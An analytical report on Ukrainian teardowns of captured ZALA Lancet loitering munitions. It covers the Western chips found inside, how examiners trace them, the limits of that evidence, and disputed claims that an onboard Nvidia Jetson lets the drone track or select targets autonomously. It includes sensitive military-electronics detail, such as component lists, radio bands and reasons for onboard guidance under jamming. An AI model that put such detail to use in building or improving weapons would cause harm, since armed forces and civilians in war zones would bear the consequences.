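# Teardowns of captured ZALA Lancet drones and the Western electronics inside them

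## What is the Lancet, and how does a captured one become evidence?

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until a target is found and then dives into it, destroying itself. ZALA Aero Group, an Izhevsk drone maker owned by the arms company Kalashnikov Concern, unveiled it at a Moscow arms fair in 2019. Russian forces tried it in Syria and have used it in Ukraine since the summer of 2022, mostly against artillery, radars and air defence systems well behind the front. Some Lancets crash, fail to explode or are shot down. Ukrainian specialists take these apart, in what is called a teardown, to identify the components and their makers. Most of the parts they have identified are foreign, which raises the question of how ZALA obtained them while under Western sanctions. Some Lancets also contain an Nvidia computer, and it is unclear how much of the attack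 this lets the drone carry out by itself.

### The aircraft and its crew

The Lancet has two sets of X-shaped wings, which make it agile. Its small composite body shows up poorly on radar and its electric motor is quiet (Bilousova, Shapoval and Vlasiuk, 2023, *Strengthening Sanctions on Foreign Components in Russian Military Drones*). Two soldiers carry it to the launch point in a case, unfold it and fire it from a catapult, according to Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

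Army Recognition reported ZALA's original figures for the larger 2019 model as a weight of 12 kg, a 3 kg payload, 40 minutes of flight time and a speed of 80 to 110 km/h. The 300 km/h that press accounts often give as the top speed is the speed of the final dive. Nets have stopped Lancets, but in November 2026 Lenta.ru's *Удар «Ланцета» сочли неизбежным* (2026) relayed ZALA's claim that the drone dives at up to 300 km/h once its guidance system has locked on, and that escape is then practically impossible.

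Range is harder to establish because it depends on the radio link as well as the battery. The usual figure is 40 km, but the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023) reports that in autumn 2023 Lancets hit two Ukrainian jets at an airbase about 65 km from the nearest Russian-held ground. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) gives the current main model a range of 100 km, sometimes more, when a second drone relays the signal.

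Lancet crews normally use a second drone like this. It is a reconnaissance aircraft, often ZALA's own Z-16, that finds the target, stays overhead and relays the radio signal between the Lancet and its crew. A Russian drone operator told Mironov (2026), in *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, that his team had kept the link to a Lancet almost down to the ground this way. The Lancet's operator steers it to the target using video from a camera in its nose. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention, the NACP (2024), also describes a drone that follows its target and attacks on the operator's command. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU), the country's military intelligence agency, gave much the same account in March 2026, as reported in ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). The DIU added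 that the Russians were trying to introduce elements of autonomous targeting.

The Lancet's warhead, which is small for its targets, began as a 3 kg shaped charge, an explosive that drives a jet of metal through armour. Ukrainska Pravda now counts at least 15 variants of up to 5 kg. Army Recognition's *Russia presents ZALA Z-51E kamikaze drone to Malaysia for rapid strikes* reports that about 30 percent of strikes destroy the target and another 50 percent damage it, but does not name the data set behind these figures.

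### Sorting out the names

The Lancet launched in 2019 in two models, the Lancet-1 and the larger Lancet-3. The Russian designations instead combine the word *izdeliye* ("item" or "product") with a number. Izdeliye 52 is the smaller of the two current types and has front and rear wings of equal size. Izdeliye 51 is bigger, with rear wings smaller than the front ones, a thermal camera and a laser sensor that lets it explode short of a protective net. Ukrainska Pravda dates the 51 to 2023 and calls it the main model today, so the numbers do not follow order of age. The same article also uses "Izdeliye-51" for the 2019 original, an example of how loosely people apply these names. English-language reports and Ukrainian databases still use "Lancet-3" as a general label, which is not enough to identify the airframe in a teardown.

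Izdeliye 53 is a separate folding design that soldiers fire from a tube. ZALA's chief designer said on Russian television in 2023 that it had passed battlefield tests without human involvement. The Kyiv Independent found no independent confirmation that anyone had used it in Ukraine.

An E at the end of a model name marks an export version. Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Unveils Lancet-E System at Army 2024* (2024) announced an export set made up of a Z-16E reconnaissance drone and two munitions, the 51E and 52E. Mandal's *DSA 2026* describes the versions displayed in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026, which carry the further suffix IR, for infrared. The suffix denotes thermal-imaging guidance, according to Novichkov's *Dubai Airshow 2025*. ZALA also advertises automatic target detection and identification for the export set, but says the software is in the reconnaissance drone.

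The figures below are the manufacturer's and sellers' own, as Army Recognition, Mandal and Novichkov report them.

| Name | What it is | Payload | Range | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-1 | Smaller 2019 model | 1 kg | not given | 30 min |
| Lancet-3 | Larger 2019 model | 3 kg | 40 km | 40 min |
| Izdeliye 52E-IR | Smaller export model | 3 kg | 35 km | 30 min |
| Izdeliye 51E-IR | Larger export model | 5 kg | 45 km | 50 min |

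The Lancet's design keeps changing under the same name, so a wreck from 2023 is weak evidence about a Lancet built in 2026. In July 2026, Lenta.ru's *ВС России получили новую модификацию «Ланцета»* (2026) repeated a Telegram channel's report of another modification, with a new antenna on top of the fuselage.

### From wreck to parts list

A Lancet that works as intended leaves little to study, so the useful specimens are duds and drones caught in nets or shot down by air defences. One that was shot down fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv on 16 March 2026, and examiners found around 50 foreign components in it, according to Vlasiuk in *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons*.

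Soldiers recover the wreck, and specialists identify what is inside. The NACP credits a state forensic institute and other research centres for the identifications in its database. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian intel shows Western tech in Russian weapons* reports that the DIU prepared a display of recovered parts with a forensic institute in Kyiv. The DIU also has its own research institute, whose staff showed components from Russian weapons to diplomats at a sanctions forum in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *ГУР показало іноземні компоненти, які росія використовує у виробництві зброї* (2026).

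The examiners first separate the aircraft into working units, such as the satellite navigation receiver or the rangefinder. Each unit contains a circuit board with chips on it. A chip's casing usually carries a part number or a shortened code for one, often with a maker's logo and a string that identifies the production batch. The examiners photograph these markings and look them up in the manufacturer's catalogue. Some chips also have a date code that shows roughly when they were made, and the weapon cannot have been finished before then. The wreck in Kyiv contained an American pulse transformer made in November 2024, so someone worked on that Lancet that month or later.

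Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, goes further by trying to trace who handled the components. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a joint report with the organisation, describes its method. Investigators photograph the components, record their markings in a database and, where they can, send formal tracing requests to manufacturers, governments and intermediaries. Only this tracing can turn a chip into evidence about a sale. It depends on legible markings, and Vlasiuk writes that in the past year examiners have more often found them deliberately destroyed.

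### Who publishes the results

Ukraine's military showed the insides of a downed Lancet as early as March 2023, including chips from the American firms Nvidia and Xilinx. The NACP, an anti-corruption body that took on sanctions work during the war, added Lancet parts to its own database in February 2024. The largest public collection is now the DIU's War and Sanctions portal. DroneXL (2026), a trade blog, found 5,534 components from 190 weapon units there at the start of March 2026. By 13 November, the counter on War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* showed 6,377 components and 214 units.

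Two research groups study the wreckage indirectly. Faragasso, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, used photographs and other open sources. The 2023 paper by Bilousova and colleagues came out of sanctions research at the Kyiv School of Economics and covers 174 foreign components from three drone families, including the Lancet.

These publishers are less independent of one another than they may appear. Faragasso's source for the Nvidia module is a news report on the military's March 2023 display, and the authorities showed the wreck mentioned by the Kyiv Independent that same month. Agreement between two such accounts adds very little evidence. The people involved also overlap. Vlasiuk, who co-authored the Kyiv School of Economics paper, became the Ukrainian president's envoy for sanctions policy in 2024.

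### One record, field by field

On 25 October 2024 the DIU published a page about a single chip, War & Sanctions' *UAV "Lancet-3", Tail Number 56. 024Z111 525* (2024). The tail number in the heading links the chip to one airframe, and readers can use it to find the other pages about the same aircraft.

The line below the heading gives the unit where the examiners found the chip, "Range-finder". A Lancet needs a range-finder to explode at a chosen distance from its target. Faragasso explains that exploding at a distance defeats the protective cages that interfere with the impact fuses of other drones.

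The component is a "CAN Bus Transceiver". CAN stands for controller area network, a two-wire connection developed for cars so that many small electronic units can exchange short messages over shared wiring. The transceiver converts signals from a unit's processor into voltages on the wires, and back again. In a rangefinder, it probably sends the measured distance to the rest of the aircraft. This is an inference from the type of part, since nobody recorded the messages.

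The markings "VP232" and "29MAOPL" come next. VP232 is a short code that Texas Instruments prints on a transceiver it sells as the SN65HVD232. 29MAOPL looks like a production code, which the company could perhaps match to a batch. The DIU does not explain this second marking.

The record lists the manufacturer as Texas Instruments and its headquarters country as the United States. The fields for an extended description and additional information are empty. The record also lacks the part's origin, country and date of manufacture, application and supply chain, and the DIU asks readers at the foot of the page for anything they know about these.

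A second War & Sanctions record with the same tail number covers a voltage regulator, also from Texas Instruments, in the satellite navigation unit. A third record, *UAV "Lancet"*, has no tail number. It lists a Texas Instruments chip in an "Optical rangefinder and warhead control unit" as SN65VND232, which looks like a typing error for SN65HVD232. If it is, and if the record concerns a different aircraft, ZALA used the same part in the same place at least twice, which would be better evidence of a standard design than either record alone.

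### What a marked chip cannot prove

The rangefinder record does not show who sold the transceiver, or to whom. Texas Instruments may have supplied a distributor that then supplied another, and the unlawful step may have come several sales later. Hayes reports no evidence that any of the manufacturers in the Conflict Armament Research sample exported such parts directly to Russia after the 2022 invasion and the sanctions that followed, or knew beforehand of the military use.

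One airframe also cannot represent the whole fleet. Even Conflict Armament Research, which has well over 12,000 components on file, warns that its teams reach only a portion of the recovered material and that its data do not show the full make-up of any weapon. Component counts can also change as they are repeated. In March 2026, the DIU listed 62 components, most of them foreign, for the Lancet and a smaller drone called the Scalpel combined. A month later, Army Recognition reported more than 60 foreign parts in the Lancet alone, which may well be the same count with the Scalpel no longer mentioned.

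Software is a larger gap in the evidence. A transceiver does one job, so an examiner can infer a good deal about its use from its presence. But a general-purpose computer can run almost any program, so finding one in a wreck shows only what the weapon could have done. To learn what it did, an examiner would need the programs or logs from its memory, and the portal's component pages have no field for either. Even a program that recognises vehicles would not show whether a person still chose the target.

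A chip with an American company's name on it may not have been made in America. Many firms only design their chips and pay plants elsewhere, often in Asia, to make them. Some of the marked parts are counterfeits, as the brand owners have confirmed to Conflict Armament Research. In the paper by Bilousova and colleagues, American-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the foreign drone components sampled. In the same paper's data on Russian imports of similar classes of goods, only 4 percent by value originated in the United States. The first figure covers recovered parts and the second covers national trade, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show why a company's headquarters country shouldn't be read as the place its parts were made.

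Most of the publishers are open about wanting to influence policy. The DIU says its releases are meant to strengthen sanctions pressure, and its portal lists demands on national governments. Faragasso and the Kyiv School of Economics both end by calling for tighter controls. Their summaries therefore call for more caution than a clear photograph of a chip, which any engineer can check against a catalogue. For example, the NACP's announcement of February 2024 includes the battery among the Lancet parts that Russia does not produce. Faragasso, who also argued for tighter controls, had identified the battery as the only Russian component in the images he reviewed.

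## Which foreign parts have been found inside, and what do they do?

### The teardowns of 2023

In February 2023, the Ukrainian General Staff's directorate for electronic and cyber warfare issued the earliest detailed parts list, in guidance on countering the Lancet that it wrote with a military institute in Zhytomyr. The electronic-warfare specialists behind the list were looking for ways to jam the drone, not arguing for sanctions. The German version, Militär Aktuell's *RADIOELEKTRONISCHE GEGENMASSNAHMEN GEGEN DROHNE „LANZET“* (2023), is a machine translation of a Russian translation, and the translator could not say whether the original was genuine. Faragasso cites a Ukrainian document with the same subject, issuer and month, so a forgery seems unlikely, but translation may have introduced errors into the part numbers.

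The specialists had two electronic assemblies but not a complete aircraft, so they could only infer from published footage that the video transmitter sat near the nose. One assembly was the command and telemetry radio, which receives the operator's instructions and sends back flight data. It consisted of two stacked circuit boards, the second of which held a satellite navigation receiver from the Swiss company u-blox. The other assembly was the board that transmits the camera's pictures. A data connection led from it to a separate video-processing board, but the guidance lists no chips from that board.

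The missing board matters because the Lancet's disputed abilities would depend on image processing. Evidence about the board emerged a month later, when Ukrainian media reported on 19 March 2023 that the military had shown the insides of a captured Lancet. A report the next day named two American parts. One was the Jetson TX2, a computer about the size of a bank card that Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision. The other was a Zynq chip from Xilinx, which combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA, a set of circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

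### One captured Lancet and many repetitions

Later writers often describe the TX2 as a standard feature of the Lancet, a claim that Faragasso's survey did much to spread. The survey's newest source is a US regulatory notice of 6 December 2023, so it appeared at least eight months after the display. Yet its source for the TX2 is a news report of that display, and its two general references for downed and dismantled Lancets, dated 19 and 20 March 2023, concern the same event.

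Other publications then repeated the claim. In May 2024, Asia Times' *Russia's killer Lancet drone runs on American AI* (2024) called the TX2 a key component of the drone's "alleged" artificial intelligence. Army Technology's profile of the Lancet omits "alleged" and presents the module as the source of autonomous object tracking. The published identification of this model appears to rest on only one captured aircraft. That is decent evidence that ZALA put a TX2 in at least one Lancet by early 2023, but weak evidence of how many others had one.

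The appendix to the paper by Bilousova and colleagues, published in August 2023, five months after the display, lists 19 types of Lancet component by manufacturer. Analog Devices made six of them and Texas Instruments three, both American companies. Xilinx is also listed, but Nvidia is not. The researchers may have worked from an older list or from wrecks in which the Nvidia module had not survived. Some Lancets may also never have had one.

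The NACP's database gave a similar total at the end of that year. Fornusek (2023), in *Most of 2,500 foreign components Ukraine found in Russian weapons*, reported at least 17 American parts in the Lancet, one Swiss and one Taiwanese, which also makes 19. The NACP's head of sanctions work contributed to the August paper, so both sources probably used the same list.

### Ukrainian records from 2024

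In its February 2024 announcement, the NACP gave no part numbers but described the drone's navigation system, battery, optics and engine as imported. It also mentioned a foreign-made camera that helps the drone track its target.

The DIU's records are more useful because each shows a particular chip in a particular unit. On 1 June 2024 the DIU published War & Sanctions' *Microcontroller architecture ARM7 NXP LPC2368FBD100* (2024), which places a microcontroller, a very small computer that runs one device, in the command and telemetry radio. The Dutch company NXP makes the chip. Two more records from that day, War & Sanctions' *STM32 microcontroller* (2024) and War & Sanctions' *Voltage regulator LM22672* (2024), cover parts from the unit that measures distance and controls the warhead.

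The DIU calls the radio unit a "command and telemetry radio line with a navigation system". This closely matches the name in the General Staff's guidance, so both teams probably examined the same design. The June records give no tail number, so the teams may even have examined the same module, and it is unclear whether the three chips came from one aircraft. The October 2024 records share a tail number, which indicates that those parts came from one aircraft.

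### The Lancets sent to Kyiv in March 2026

The Lancet that fell in central Kyiv on 16 March 2026 is the best-known specimen, but an unusual one. Kyiv is more than 200 km from the Russian border and about 90 km from Belarus, and Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, at first said that no Lancet could physically get there. A day later, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister advisor* (2026), he said that Russia had launched 40 Lancets for propaganda, with extra batteries in place of their warheads, alongside Shaheds (larger attack drones of Iranian design) carrying Lancet fragments.

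Markic (2026), in *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv*, discussed the possibility that a Shahed had dropped the fragments, rather than the Lancet flying there itself, and noted that the published photographs did not show how many Lancets there were. On 23 March the DIU identified the remains as a Lancet and suggested that Russia had upgraded the weapon. If Beskrestnov is right about the batteries, these aircraft differed from the ones used at the front, so the parts inside them may not be typical of ordinary production.

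Vlasiuk, the sanctions envoy, gave the first account of the electronics. According to Khomenko's report of it in *Russian Lancet Drones Reaching Kyiv Equipped With Western Technology, Ukraine Says*, the recovered drones held at least 50 key components from the United States, Switzerland, China, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Russia. The drones had a camera, extra memory, a processor that the account does not name, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar may be the laser sensor that the Izdeliye 51 uses to gauge its distance from a target.

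Reports soon differed on what the figure of 50 counted. hromadske's *Lancet drones that attacked Kyiv contain components from Western countries* attributes all 50 to Western manufacture, then lists China and Russia among the countries of origin. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Lancet drones striking Kyiv contain at least 50 foreign-made components* has the same contradiction between headline and text. Vlasiuk added to the confusion in an article published within days, where he wrote of around 50 foreign-made components in one drone. His examples of origin countries now included Italy and Japan but not China or Russia, though he may have had newer results by then. The safest reading of the published evidence is that examiners identified about 50 parts, at least some of them Russian.

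The DIU's total of 62 components covers the Lancet and the Scalpel together, and the agency gave no separate figure for the Lancet. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* quotes the agency as saying that most of these components were foreign. The summary of UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* misreports this as 62 foreign components, although the article itself quotes the DIU correctly. The DIU's count could overlap with Vlasiuk's, so adding the two could count some components twice.

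### Which Jetson did the DIU report in 2026?

The same DIU release reopened the question of Nvidia hardware in the Lancet. According to ArmyInform, the attempt to automate some of the drone's targeting involved artificial intelligence modules, "in particular solutions based on Nvidia Jetson". The DIU did not name the model or say that the module came from the Kyiv wreck, although readers could easily assume it did, because the DIU discusses that wreck one paragraph earlier.

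Interfax-Ukraine's *Lancet downed in central Kyiv likely equipped with AI* (2026) reports that, within hours of the crash, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express called it highly probable that the aircraft used artificial intelligence, citing its own sources while the analysis was still under way. Markic adds that the drones apparently had mesh modems, radios that pass messages from one drone to the next. They also had coloured dots like those on the V2U, another Russian drone in which the DIU had found similar technology. The dots and modems suggest that the Lancets were meant to fly as a group, but they are weaker evidence about the computer inside than a photograph of it would be.

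The DIU has been more specific about the Shahed-136. War & Sanctions' *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025), which the DIU published in June 2025, identifies one of Nvidia's newer models in that drone. The 2026 release describes the module in the Shahed as "similar" to the one in the Lancet. ZALA may therefore have moved to the Orin as well, but "similar" is too vague to confirm it. The TX2 of March 2023 remains the only Jetson model that anyone has publicly tied to a particular captured Lancet.

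### What the parts do

The table lists the parts that these teardowns identify most precisely. The February 2023 guidance names u-blox as the maker of the navigation receiver but gives only part numbers for the radio chips, so the makers shown for those chips come from matching the numbers to commercial products. The country is where the company has its headquarters, and the date is that of an early published report.

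| Subsystem | Part | Maker and country | Function | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Jetson TX2 | Nvidia, United States | Runs image-analysis software | March 2023 |
| Image processing or video link | Zynq | Xilinx, United States | Fast processing of video or radio signals | March 2023 |
| Video link | AD9364 | Analog Devices, United States | Converts video data into a radio signal | February 2023 |
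| Video link | TQP9111 | Qorvo, United States | Amplifies the signal | February 2023 |
| Navigation | LEA-M8S | u-blox, Switzerland | Works out position from satellites | February 2023 |
| Command and telemetry | XE1205 (two) | Semtech, United States | Receives commands and sends flight data | February 2023 |
| Command and telemetry | LPC2368 | NXP, Netherlands | Runs the radio unit | June 2024 |
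| Rangefinder and warhead control | STM32 | STMicroelectronics, Switzerland | Runs the unit | June 2024 |
| Rangefinder and warhead control | LM22672 | Texas Instruments, United States | Lowers the supply voltage for the chips | June 2024 |
| Rangefinder | SN65HVD232 | Texas Instruments, United States | Exchanges messages with other units | October 2024 |
| Motor | AXI 5330 | Model Motors, Czech Republic | Turns the propeller | August 2023 |
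| Battery | Lithium polymer pack | AccumStation, Russia | Powers the aircraft | December 2023 |

The Zynq's entry is vague because no published teardown explains how the Lancet divides work between its processors. Bilousova and colleagues suggest that such a chip could detect and track objects in the camera's video. But engineers often pair a Zynq with a transceiver from the AD9364's family to build a digital radio, and the Lancet has an AD9364. The Zynq may therefore have prepared pictures for transmission while the Jetson analysed them, or it may have done some of both jobs.

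The drone sends pictures to its operator through a flat antenna, 38 mm square, that faces the ground. It receives commands over a different radio with two transceivers, one for 868 to 870 MHz and the other for 902 to 928 MHz. Many civilian devices can use the first band in Europe and the second in the Americas without individual licences. Suitable chips are cheap and common, which may be why the designers chose these bands.

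Two of the sources conflict on the navigation receiver. Faragasso writes that the u-blox module has anti-jamming and anti-spoofing abilities that have defeated Ukrainian electronic warfare. Spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that a receiver miscalculates its position. He cites the General Staff's guidance for these abilities, but the version of the guidance in Militär Aktuell describes the module as a conventional civilian product and says spoofing should work. It also says that Russian forces stopped jamming satellite navigation in an area just before launching a Lancet there. They would have had less reason to do this if the receiver could cope with jamming. The module may well have some built-in protection, as many commercial receivers do, but the guidance does not support Faragasso's stronger claim.

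The STM32 in the rangefinder and warhead unit probably reads the measured distance and helps control when the charge goes off. STM32 is a large product family, and the DIU's record doesn't include a full model number, so it is hard to say more about what this chip can do.

The motor is a brushless electric type that hobbyists use in model aeroplanes. In some of the images Faragasso reviewed, someone had taped over the AXI logo. Bilousova and colleagues also found Model Motors markings on a Lancet motor, but they report that one of ZALA's main suppliers had imported Chinese motors too, so later Lancets may use a different motor.

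Few of the identified parts are Russian. Faragasso attributes the battery to the Russian brand AccumStation, but the NACP disagrees. Both could be right if a Russian company assembles the packs from foreign cells, though neither discusses the cells. ZALA claims on its website to make the camera and the carbon-fibre airframe itself, but the NACP describes the camera as foreign-made. ZALA may be shaping the airframe from imported cloth, since Bilousova and colleagues list carbon-fibre fabric among the materials whose supply to Russia should be restricted. Vlasiuk's first statement on the Kyiv drones includes Russia among the countries of origin, but the published accounts do not name the Russian parts.

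## What does an Nvidia Jetson show about how the Lancet finds and follows targets?

### What the TX2 can do

The Jetson TX2 that Ukraine's military displayed in March 2023 has 8 GB of memory and a graphics processor from Nvidia's Pascal family. It draws about 7.5 watts in its most power-efficient mode, roughly as much as a household LED bulb. A graphics processor does many simple calculations at once, which suits image analysis because that largely consists of repeating the same operation on every pixel.

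The processors can exchange up to 59.7 GB of data with the memory each second. A camera producing 30 uncompressed high-definition colour frames a second, at about 6 MB each, would use less than 1 percent of that capacity. Image-recognition programs need far more because they process millions of stored values for every frame.

Some accounts exaggerate the module's power. Israel Noticias, in a Spanish adaptation of a February 2024 Forbes article by David Hambling, credits the TX2 with 30 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates it at about 1.3 trillion, and the higher figure is closer to its rating for a later Jetson, the Xavier. The TX2 is still fast enough for demanding work. The same article cites the Skydio 2, a civilian camera drone that uses a TX2 to follow a person and avoid obstacles on its own.

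### Why process the video on board?

A computer on the ground could also analyse the Lancet's video, but it would need one radio link to receive the video and another to send commands back. Jamming can break either link, and so can hills or trees as the drone descends. The ground computer would also have to work from a compressed copy with less detail, because uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second comes to about 1.5 gigabits a second, more than a typical small drone's transmitter can send.

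Ukraine has the same problem with Russian jamming. Janes reported from a NATO-Ukraine forum in Kraków that Ukrainian forces were using drones that can attack pre-selected targets on their own because these are less susceptible to jamming.

The Lancet's speed is another reason. At 300 km/h, the top dive speed ZALA claims, it covers about 83 metres a second, or 2.8 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. If sending a picture down and a command back takes half a second in total, the drone flies another 42 metres before the operator's correction takes effect.

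Losing the link altogether is worse. If jamming cuts it two seconds before impact, the drone still has about 167 metres to fly, and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h will move 28 metres in that time. Nobody on the ground can correct for that movement, but software on the drone can. (The half-second and two-second figures are only examples, not measurements of a Lancet.)

### Four uses for the same computer

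These are good reasons to put an image computer in a Lancet, but they do not show what ZALA used it for. The simplest use is to compress the video for transmission and stabilise it by shifting each frame to cancel out the aircraft's shaking. In that case, the operator would still do all the finding and aiming.

In target tracking, a person marks an object, and the software searches each new frame for the patch of pixels that best matches that object. It can then steer the drone to keep the patch in the centre of the picture. The software does not need to classify the object, so it can follow a haystack as well as a tank.

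Engineers train target recognition software on labelled pictures so that it can classify new objects into categories such as "tank" or "howitzer". The software can display its result and leave the decision to a person. Target selection becomes autonomous if the software passes the result straight to the guidance system and the drone attacks without anyone's approval.

| Function | What a person still does | What would establish it |
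|---|---|---|
| Compression and stabilisation | Finds the target and steers | Wiring from the camera through the computer to the transmitter, or a video-encoding program in its memory |
| Target tracking | Picks the target | Uncut footage of a marker staying on a moving object, plus control logs to show that software was steering |
| Target recognition | Decides whether to attack | The trained program and its list of categories |
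| Autonomous target selection | At most, chooses the area | Code that leads from recognition to attack without approval, and evidence that nobody confirmed the target by radio |

Hardware is especially poor evidence of whether a drone only recognizes targets or also selects them on its own. Zak Kallenborn, a drone researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Hambling that attacking a type of target once the software has identified it does not seem to take very complex processing. Both kinds of drone could use the same computer and differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's confirmation.

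A Jetson could also help with navigation. Defence Matters' *Ukraine intelligence exposes internals of Russian Lancet and Scalpel loitering munitions* lists navigation, recognition and help in the final phase of an attack as possible uses of the Lancet's onboard processing.

### What Faragasso and ZALA claimed in 2023

Faragasso claims more than the hardware supports. His key findings state as fact that the Jetson lets the drone "autonomously seek and track specific objects alone or in groups". He is more cautious in the body of his report, where he writes that the Lancet is "purported" to have artificial intelligence and "reportedly" attacks in groups. He also writes that Russian designers could program such a module to identify potential targets and relay them to an operator on the ground, which would leave the decision with a person.

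His source for group attacks is a July 2023 Forbes article by Hambling about a new "swarming" version of the Lancet that Russia had put on display. The article is not a teardown, and the new version was probably the tube-launched Izdeliye 53, which appeared on Russian television that month. Drones that attack as a group need a way to coordinate, such as a radio link between them and software to divide up the targets, and finding a TX2 does not prove the Lancet has either. The mesh modems that Markic described in the 2026 Kyiv wreckage are more relevant to this claim than the Jetson.

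In a television interview in July 2023, four months after the Ukrainian display, ZALA's general director, Aleksandr Zakharov, denied that the Lancet used artificial intelligence. According to Israel Noticias, he said it worked through specific algorithms and decision-making processes instead. The disagreement may have been about terminology. Tracking can work without a trained neural network, and a drone that picked targets by fixed rules would still be autonomous.

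Other Russians made much bolder claims. That December, the military analyst Mikhail Kuzovkin told the channel REN TV that the Lancet no longer needed an operator to assign it a target. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones at the research organisation CNA, told Hambling that some accounts called the Lancet semi-automatic and others fully autonomous. He attributed this to the Russian defence ministry's wish to promote the Lancet as revolutionary.

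### "Target acquired": the videos of 2023 and 2024

The first public evidence of a new function came from a video of an attack on 18 October 2023 against an RM-70, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, near Toretsk in eastern Ukraine. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* reports that the operator first held the vehicle inside a large square on the screen. A green border then appeared with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stayed on the vehicle until the strike.

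Russian Telegram channels took this as a sign that the Lancet could now detect and recognise targets independently, according to EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets*. Some thought the drone was an Izdeliye 53. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express disagreed on both points. It identified the drone as an ordinary Lancet because its two sets of wings were of equal length, which fits the Izdeliye 52, and suggested that ZALA had updated the software. It also thought the system was helping an operator aim. This is the better reading, because a person had already put the vehicle in the square before the message appeared. The video is good evidence of tracking, but it does not show whether the software could tell a rocket launcher from a lorry.

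The Izdeliye 53 got similar publicity the same month. Ivashkiv (2023), in *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets*, cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, for an unconfirmed report that Russian forces had begun using the drone on 21 October with a system that could reportedly tell types of target apart.

By February 2024, Hambling had found the lock message and moving box in only a limited number of videos, which showed attacks on targets such as tanks and artillery. In one from 29 January, a Lancet approached a CV-90 infantry fighting vehicle with the target apparently locked, then swerved at the last moment into a heap of debris. He found neither the message nor the box in any video from about the previous two weeks. He concluded that ZALA had released automatic target recognition too early and withdrawn it.

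The failure in the CV-90 video may have come from simple tracking rather than target recognition, because a tracker can shift from a vehicle to a nearby patch of rubble with a similar pattern without classifying either. The videos also cover only two weeks and are a selective sample, because Russian units choose which attacks to publish and seldom post their misses.

Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, published later that February, put the argument to three specialists, who all found it plausible. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had just written in a report that claims of autonomous target identification and attack by the Lancet were "unverified". Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation of Hambling's theory was possible. The article notes that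 the footage alone does not show whether the box was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. Determining whether ZALA had withdrawn the feature would require Russian documents or the drone's code.

If ZALA did withdraw the feature, it did so only briefly. On 1 March, SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the Lancet's display now showed the names of vehicles, such as the Leopard 2 tank and the 2S1 Gvozdika, a self-propelled howitzer, instead of the general lock message. ZALA may therefore have been replacing the old display when Hambling noticed its absence. If the software generated the names and nobody added them by hand, they are better evidence of recognition than a box is. But a scout drone was still finding the targets first, and the labels would mainly help a person watching the screen.

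### ZALA's later descriptions

ZALA itself gave the clearest description of the current system in June 2026, when it told the Russian news agency TASS about IRRA, its guidance and recognition system. According to Lenta.ru, IRRA marks potential targets, the operator confirms one, and the drone then locks on and follows it by itself. If the radio link then fails, the Lancet can still complete the attack. The claim in the article's headline that it can do so without human participation applies only after a person has approved the target. On this description, the Lancet recognizes and tracks targets but does not select them autonomously.

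Several other Russian accounts fit this description. www1.ru (2025), a Russian technology news site, reported ZALA's claim that targeting was now "fully automatic", then explained that the operator points to an object and the Lancet tracks it. ZALA's *Russian Defense Ministry* calls the guidance "semiautomatic" and refers to strikes on confirmed targets.

In June 2026 the Russian military's television channel, Zvezda, described an attack in which an operator found an armoured vehicle and followed it before an artificial intelligence system locked on. Zvezda said the vehicle was travelling at more than 130 km/h. ZALA originally gave the Lancet's speed as 80 to 110 km/h, so either the drone has become much faster or Zvezda's account is exaggerated.

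The more ambitious claims are also less precise. www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) describes IRRA as a neural network that recognises types of target and guides the munition to their weakest points. It also says the Lancet finds, identifies and attacks targets without the operator's intervention "in the final flight segment". This wording doesn't rule out an operator having approved the target a few seconds earlier.

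It is also unclear which aircraft does the searching. Novichkov (2025) reported in *IDEX 2025*, from an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, that the export munitions themselves could automatically search for and identify priority targets. But ZALA's *Intelligence reconnaissance* describes IRRA on the Z-16 reconnaissance drone, which sends target details to strike units. Someone could describe the whole system as finding its own targets even if the Lancet only attacked what the Z-16 and its crew had found.

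Footage from August 2026 added little. Lenta.ru reported that a Russian Telegram channel had studied a Lancet video with recognition graphics and guessed that the drone measured several features of the object, then classified it as suitable for attack. The channel relied on the detection distance and other indirect signs in the display to guess how the software worked, much as others had done with the October 2023 video.

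In November 2026, ZALA announced Arsenal, an onboard computer system that it says fits all its drones. According to Lenta.ru, the company claims that Arsenal can search for, classify and track objects autonomously, and find its position without satellites. It processes video in flight without constantly transmitting to the ground. It also displays each moving object's speed, size, direction and distance, so ZALA evidently expects someone to watch at least some of the time. ZALA does not say in the announcement who approves an attack.

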